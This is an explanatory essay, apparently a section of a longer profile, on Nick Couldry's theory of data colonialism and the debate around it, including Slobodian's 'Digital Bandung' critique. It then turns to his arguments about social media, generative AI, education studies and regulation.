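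Couldry and Mejias had already acknowledged many academic predecessors in the 2021 article. They start with "postcolonial computing", a term from a 2010 conference paper on how computer systems are designed, and say they found some of the other work only after publishing their book. Jim Thatcher, David O'Sullivan and Dillon Mahmoudi had proposed the phrase "data colonialism" before them, in 2016, as a metaphor.

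Couldry and Mejias claim that a new stage of colonialism is literally under way, and they reject the use of the term as a metaphor. This also distinguishes their work from two similar concepts. Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism" is about American companies' power in the Global South, which continues an older economic imperialism, and Mirca Madianou's "technocolonialism" is about data practices in humanitarian aid. Couldry and Mejias's thesis is more ambitious, but calling them "founders" is too strong. Their survey mentions activists much less than scholars, so it does not really answer Nothias's point.

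### Too colonial, or not decolonial enough?

Some critics doubt that the theory describes colonialism. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argued in 2019 that platforms do not expand by brutal physical violence, so "data extractivism" would be a more accurate term. They also thought datafication would not develop in Latin America as it had in Europe and North America, because the region's digital infrastructure was weaker. Couldry and Mejias replied that colonisers themselves came to rely on other methods, including law and supposedly scientific record-keeping. On infrastructure, they pointed out that China reached intense datafication in less than half a century and that American companies are extending internet access elsewhere.

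Calzati's *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* (2020) objected that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism, the quantification sector and the self as if each had a fixed essence, especially in the case of China. Couldry and Mejias found it "curious" that anyone should see general theory as itself a colonising move. They said that a universal ambition needs a critique on the same scale, though resistance will always be local. This is a reasonable defence of having a general theory, but it does not show that this one fits China, where the state's part in datafication is so different.

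The 2021 article also drew two commentaries in the same journal. One praised the theory but found it not decolonial enough. Decolonial thinkers who follow the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano are concerned above all with Europe's belief that it can judge everyone else's knowledge from a neutral position. The commentary argued that Couldry and Mejias make this secondary to the extraction of resources. A liberal could accept their whole account and conclude that the world needs better privacy laws, or a government could use it to demand national control of data, without having to question European ideas of knowledge.

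Couldry and Ali Mejias replied the same year in *Response on 'The decolonial turn in data and technology research'* (2021). The original article already contained a partial defence, since it placed at colonialism's core a vision of the world's resources that allows a few people to claim them as if by universal reason. They went further in the 2022 interview with Numerico and said the task was to end the West's claim to own rationality, not to give up rationality itself. Still, their definitions of data colonialism nearly always begin with the taking of data, so the commentary was right about the emphasis.

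The other commentary argued for more attention to what people do with data systems. Its example was an Indian entrepreneur who wanted to lend money to women selling fish by the roadside. A moneylender charged them 20 per cent a day, and the entrepreneur planned to charge 5. After some months a woman could show a bank her repayment record and ask for a proper loan, but the entrepreneur could also sell that record to other companies. In his work on social analytics, Couldry had studied how people use data for their own purposes, but his later theory covers this much less.

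### Slobodian's "Digital Bandung"

The historian Quinn Slobodian made the most detailed case against the colonial comparison in *Digital Bandung* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), an essay on the growing number of books that describe technology companies as empires. He accepts that calling these companies empires can stir people to action, but he thinks it adds little to the analysis, partly because those who do it have too simple a picture of what empires were like.

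He argues that people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most people don't see companies collecting their data until somebody tells them. This weakens the comparison with the experience of colonised people more than it weakens the claim that something is being taken, since a person can lose property without noticing.

Slobodian also thinks critics neglect pleasure. Couldry and Mejias write about a "myth of convenience", but people really do enjoy streaming videos and save time by shopping online. He asks what follows if people do not want to be liberated.

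More than half of Americans own shares in the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds, and so profit from the collection of their own data. Slobodian suggests calling such users "digital creoles", who are exploited but also benefit. He limits this point to the Global North, and it does not apply to a content moderator in the Philippines. People who own a few shares through a pension also have no control over what a company does.

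Slobodian's best historical argument is that empires depended on local intermediaries, known as compradors, who found goods for the colonisers or governed on their behalf, and that colonial trade involved unequal exchange as well as plunder. Couldry and Mejias mention go-betweens who acted as translators, but he thinks they treat this reliance on intermediaries as a passing episode when it lasted throughout colonial history.

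Couldry and Mejias (2026) replied in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, published in the magazine *Public Seminar* on 1 December. They begin with Pope Leo XIV, who had used the word "colonialism" for the AI industry's power in an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) earlier that year. They see this as a sign of the term's appeal, but insist that it is more than a compelling metaphor. They reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of an elite, and a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. They say AI companies meet this description when they train models on almost everything writers and artists produce, and use large amounts of land and natural resources. They agree with Slobodian that capitalism still orders the world, and say they are tracing how colonialism led to capitalism's present stage. They also separate "colonialism"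 from "empire", which Slobodian's essay discusses together.

The reply makes Slobodian sound more dismissive of history than he is. He wants to use more of the colonial past, including compradors and creoles, not simply return to "plain old capitalism". Couldry and Mejias had conceded part of his case in 2022, when they said they may benefit from the system because they use gig workers and are not gig workers themselves. Their two principles are also very broad. An oil company that secures drilling rights around the world and talks about progress would seem to meet them, so the definition alone does not show what is new about data.

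The two sides also differ over what to do. Slobodian suggests a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement" in which governments build their own capacity, and he sees promise in strikes by technology workers and in users claiming a share of the profits. Couldry and Mejias had proposed a non-aligned movement five years earlier, but theirs joins individuals and communities. They warned then that technological sovereignty could be as threatening as data colonialism in the hands of nationalist governments, and gave Russia and Iran as examples.

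## What does he now say about social media and AI?

Couldry is writing a trilogy called *Humanising the Future*, in which he asks whether people can still cooperate well enough to deal with the climate crisis and other shared problems. The first volume, *The Space of the World* (2024), is about social media, and the second, *Predatory AI*, is about generative AI. He makes a similar complaint about both, that societies let companies decide something people should have decided together.

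He had been moving towards this position for some years. The Berkman Klein Center lists a 2021 article in which he said it was time to stop trusting Facebook to engineer the social world, and a 2023 workshop on what a "convivial" social media might look like.

### How businesses came to design social life

Couldry uses "the space of the world" to mean the environment that contains all the spaces where people can be social. A school playground and a family's group chat are separate social spaces. But if most people make friends, argue and keep in touch through the same few platforms, the design of those platforms affects nearly every social space at once. Couldry thinks humanity made "a huge mistake" two or three decades ago when it left this design to businesses, whose overriding goal is profit.

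Flew (2026) sets out the history behind this claim in *Nick Couldry, The Space of the World*, a review of the book. First, the Clinton administration moved digital infrastructure from public to private hands. New technology then let companies trace a person's interactions across several devices, and let platforms distribute content instantly at no cost. Companies learned to make money from advertisers by monitoring millions of people. Finally, when the damage became clear, governments decided not to regulate, which Flew calls a "non-step".

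Couldry blames the business model and the size of the resulting platforms. This model depends on keeping people engaged so that the company can sell their attention. Companies that rely on advertising want as many users as possible, but Couldry thinks social life works better on a small scale. He gives the example of a party host, who could in theory invite seven billion people but sensibly invites twenty, or perhaps a hundred, because the guests need to fit in a room and talk to each other.

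In Alves and Morato's *Interview with Nick Couldry*, he says people can accept his account of what is wrong with commercial social media even if they reject the theory of data colonialism he developed with Mejias. He regards the platforms as one important form of data colonialism, but also as a "rabbit-hole" that resulted from bad design and bad regulation.

### Trust and solidarity

Couldry's first case study is the decline of trust in institutions. A newspaper or a scientific body takes years to build its authority, but a claim on social media can become believable just by circulating, because of what "a lot of people are saying". If thousands of people share a rumour that a batch of vaccine is contaminated, others may start to treat the number of shares as evidence. A health agency can publish a correction, but many people will see it on the same platform and judge it, too, by how widely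 it is shared. Couldry therefore thinks that campaigns against misinformation can have only a limited effect.

His second case is political polarisation, especially "affective" polarisation, where people feel hostility and contempt for the other side as well as disagreeing with it. He is less interested in "filter bubbles", in which people see only content they agree with, though many researchers have looked for them. Platforms constantly invite users to like, tag and follow, so users keep showing which group they belong to, and a group defines itself partly against outsiders. Since conflict holds people's attention, the companies profit from it.

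Both trends matter to him because of climate change, which calls for solidarity between people whose interests differ greatly. Platforms encourage politics on a global scale, but no political institutions exist on that scale to turn online debate into decisions. The diarists in his Public Connection study faced a smaller version of this problem twenty years earlier. Couldry accepts that people have also used online connections to build new kinds of solidarity and political organisation, but he thinks the loss of trust and the hostility between groups make these harder to sustain.

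### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Researchers disagree sharply about whether social media harms people psychologically, especially the young. The Lisbon Council's *Social media ban makes a good headline*, a blog post from a Brussels think tank, cites a review that found a U-shaped relationship between social media use and depression. Using social media for three hours a day or more was associated with depression, but children who used it very little or not at all also had higher rates of depression than moderate users, perhaps because they were isolated.

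Couldry answers that it is "implausible" for the largest media trend of the last decade to have no connection with other major social trends. That is probably right, but it leaves open the harder questions of how large the effect is, whom it affects and which way the causation runs. An unhappy teenager, for example, may spend more time online because she is unhappy. Flew mentions other possible causes of the political trouble, including neoliberal ideas, inequality and alienation from established institutions. Deacon and Stanyer had made a similar objection to mediatization research.

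Couldry's main argument is about the conditions for politics, so it would not be refuted by a finding that social media does little harm to the average teenager's mood. It is also harder to test than a claim about mood, because nobody can compare today's societies with the same societies under differently designed platforms.

### Smaller platforms, stricter rules and public support

Couldry does not tell people to leave social media, which many could not do anyway. He proposes three kinds of change:

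- **Different design.** Platforms should operate on a scale closer to that of real communities. He points to federated social media, in which many groups run their own servers and users can still communicate across them, without a company making a profit.
- **Stronger regulation.** Governments should act together, because Big Tech can "pick them off" when they act alone.
- **Public support.** Governments should help community-based and non-commercial platforms to grow.

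The European Union, Britain and Australia already have laws on online safety or platform power. Couldry objects that even the best of these leave the platforms' business model legal. He applied this objection to age limits after Australia stopped children under 16 from holding social media accounts and the House of Lords voted for a similar policy in Britain. In *Social media age bans will fail because they are not radical enough*, Couldry (2026) called such bans a half-measure and said governments should ban business models that exploit and steer people's attention.

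Three days earlier, his old collaborator Sonia Livingstone had objected to the proposed British ban for nearly the opposite reason. In *The UK shouldn't rush to a social media ban for children*, Livingstone (2026) wanted more caution and evidence, and said children should have a voice in the decision. She and Couldry both spoke in a debate at LSE that May, as did Flew, who is more sympathetic to the Australian rules. In *Killing the chicken to scare the monkey*, the second part of his talk, Flew (2026) described a "curious progressive urge" to take those rules down.

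A government can pass an age limit soon, but banning the advertising model would mean finding another way to pay for servers and moderators. Public money is an obvious option, but Couldry thinks that nationalised social media would be more oppressive than commercial platforms in some countries. Small platforms might also make it harder to build the solidarity he wants. A network of a few thousand neighbours may be friendlier than Facebook, but climate policy needs agreement among people who would never join the same small network. Federation could help by connecting the networks, though hostility might then spread between them.

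### From social media to *Predatory AI*

Couldry believes societies are about to repeat the mistake with AI. He told Alves and Morato that he was writing a book called *Corporatizing the Mind*, which became *Predatory AI* (Couldry, 2026). Booksellers listed the hardback for about 26 November 2026 and the paperback for 17 December. The contents page lists three chapters on what intelligence is and how people reason, then one each on work, education and art.

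He had already presented much of the argument in talks, especially a keynote at the University of Bremen in October 2025. The media researcher Axel Bruns blogged from the audience, so the wording in *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence* (Bruns, 2025) is often Bruns's summary of what Couldry said.

Couldry thinks generative AI could not exist without capturing content that people have published, because training requires a vast collection of human knowledge and much of it is under copyright. Accounts of surveillance capitalism explain how companies profit from tracking people's behaviour, but a company can also train a model on a song that a musician chose to put online, without spying on her.

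Couldry's case rests more on scale and ownership than on learning from songs without paying for each one, which a defender of the companies could say human songwriters also do. A company can take in nearly all recorded music and sell the result, while a songwriter who learns from other people's music becomes one more musician among them. Licensing would answer part of this complaint, since musicians could refuse or ask for payment, but it would not affect his next two points.

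Second, what people do when they use the product can also become training data, including the questions they ask, the ideas they try out and how they change their goals as they read the answers. If a solicitor asks a chatbot for a draft contract, finds a bad clause and explains how to fix it, she gets a better contract and the company may get data on how solicitors correct contracts. Whether it does depends on the terms of service, which the company writes. Couldry expects personalised AI to take this much further, because an assistant tailored to a person's whole life must first collect data about that life.

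Third, the tools start to shape how people think. Software companies add AI to existing programs, and employers come to treat using it as a core skill. Couldry calls the way a society makes knowledge its "cognitive production", and he thinks companies are reorganising it around selling products. For example, a pupil has less reason to work out how to begin an assignment if a phone can scan it and offer the start of an answer.

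He calls the result the wrong "social contract", meaning the terms on which a society accepts AI. In Bremen he said this was not a revolution from above, because ordinary users willingly support it, but he also said people had no opportunity to resist effectively. These statements are consistent only if willingness means something weaker than free agreement. An office worker may like the AI in her word processor even though she had no say in whether her employer bought it.

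Couldry's concern with who sets the terms was already clear in *The elite contradictions of generative AI*, a blog post by Kessler and Couldry (2024). The post discusses an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who predicts that AI will radically accelerate human progress. Kessler and Couldry asked whether people want this future. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the same title, they worried that if technological progress is allowed to "colonize our future", people will find it much harder to ask "what are we doing (and why)?"

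### Does AI make people less able to think?

Couldry's most testable claim is that dependence on AI will make people lose skills. In Bremen he raised the possibility of a general "deconscientisation" of society. The word adapts the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire's term "conscientisation", the process by which people become critically aware of their situation and able to change it. Hillman and Couldry (2025) make a related argument about schools in *Infantilising education through risk-averse educational technologies of calculability*. They say that AI-driven technologies foster risk-averse learning.

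Some experimental evidence supports him. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on practice problems by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without AI, the pupils who had used it scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The version with hints raised practice marks by 127 per cent and largely avoided the later loss.

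Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with well-taught classes in a Harvard physics course (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). Each of the 194 students studied one topic with the tutor at home and another in class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had carefully written the tutor's instructions so that it took students through a problem one step at a time.

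The two experiments suggest that the design of the tool matters a great deal. This complicates a general claim that AI deskills people, but it fits Couldry's argument about who should be in charge, since educators had shaped the tool that worked well in each case. Both trials took place in 2023, with a much weaker model than students have now, and neither followed students for years, the timescale of his warning.

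In an opinion piece, *Invoking AI's harm to critical thinking is a weak defence for universities*, Richardson (2026) says universities already have a terrible record of developing complex reasoning. Couldry tends to describe the university as a place of dialogue and listening that AI threatens, but this is closer to an ideal than to what happens in a lecture with 300 students. If Richardson is right, critics of AI need to show what students would have learned without it.

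### "Artificial intelligence" as a marketing term

Couldry accepts some uses of AI. In *AI as colonial knowledge production*, a newspaper article from the early period of ChatGPT, he called it "beyond question" that AI has a major role in science, for example in sequencing the genetic code of dangerous viruses. He objected to companies offering it as the solution for everything. He told Alves and Morato that AI-based prediction is a useful supplement to many areas of human knowledge.

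He objects more strongly to the name "artificial intelligence". Following the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among others, he describes AI as probabilistic prediction from patterns in huge datasets and calls the name a marketing term. He thinks that if people accept it, they will gradually redefine intelligence and knowledge to suit the companies that sell AI, and undervalue their own minds.

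In Bremen he addressed two objections to this view. One is that critics hold a backward-looking "remainder humanism", which defines the human as whatever machines cannot yet do. The other is that AI is a new cultural technology, which efficiently represents a culture back to itself. He granted that language models are useful in some contexts, but replied that they work very differently from earlier cultural technologies.

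Couldry also said in October 2025 that visions of general AI were displacing the debate society needed about everyday uses of AI. In Bruns's summary, he called general AI faraway and possibly unattainable. AI has advanced a long way since then. By late 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. "Faraway" is therefore much harder to defend. So is his complaint in the same talk that people must constantly correct substandard output, at least in programming and mathematics. The phrase "probabilistic prediction" roughly describes how a system works, but does not show what it is unable to do.

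However, his worry about dependence applies even if AI works well. People have more reason to hand over their thinking to a capable system, and schools still have to decide what pupils should learn to do for themselves.

Couldry's warnings about control are about corporate power. In the newspaper article, he used "uncontrolled rise of AI" to mean its spread through society without enough resistance from institutions such as universities. In the Bremen keynote, as Bruns records it, and in the interview with Alves and Morato, he does not discuss whether AI systems might escape human control. His remark about general AI is about where public attention goes and does not imply that he thinks this risk is small.

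### Who could change the contract?

Couldry wants governments to slow the spread of AI products until they know more about the effects, and he strongly disagrees with the British government's AI policy. But he doubts that governments can manage alone. In Bremen he described the EU, India and Brazil as trying to regulate AI under the threat of American tariffs. He told Alves and Morato that President Lula's refusal to accept American dominance in these matters was "inspiring and important". He also looks to teachers, researchers and consumers, and wants communities to have more control over the infrastructure they use and the terms on which anyone collects their data. He thinks no one should collect data on some parts of life, such as how people are with their families.

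He thinks scholars have to take sides too. *Media and the Corporatization of Everything* (2025), the University of Colorado's notice for a talk he gave under the same title as the Bremen keynote, describes a battle between business and community for control of everyday infrastructures and raises the question of whether critical researchers should choose a side. Couldry compares the situation to the climate emergency and says researchers should be open about their values while remaining rigorous about evidence.

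Unusually for a critic of surveillance, Couldry praises part of China's approach. He thinks the Chinese government understood early that platforms would reshape society, and so was readier to deal with the consequences. He says it was the first to limit children's time on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. He also prefers China's habit of judging technology by its social consequences to a simple pro-market policy.

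Couldry qualifies this praise by saying he would not choose China's plans for Western societies. He also thinks TikTok and Douyin perfected the model of tracking people to predict what they will watch. In Bremen he described the Chinese vision as governing social life through data. A state that can limit a child's screen time can also record it, so a Western government that wanted to copy the limits would need some way to prevent the recording.
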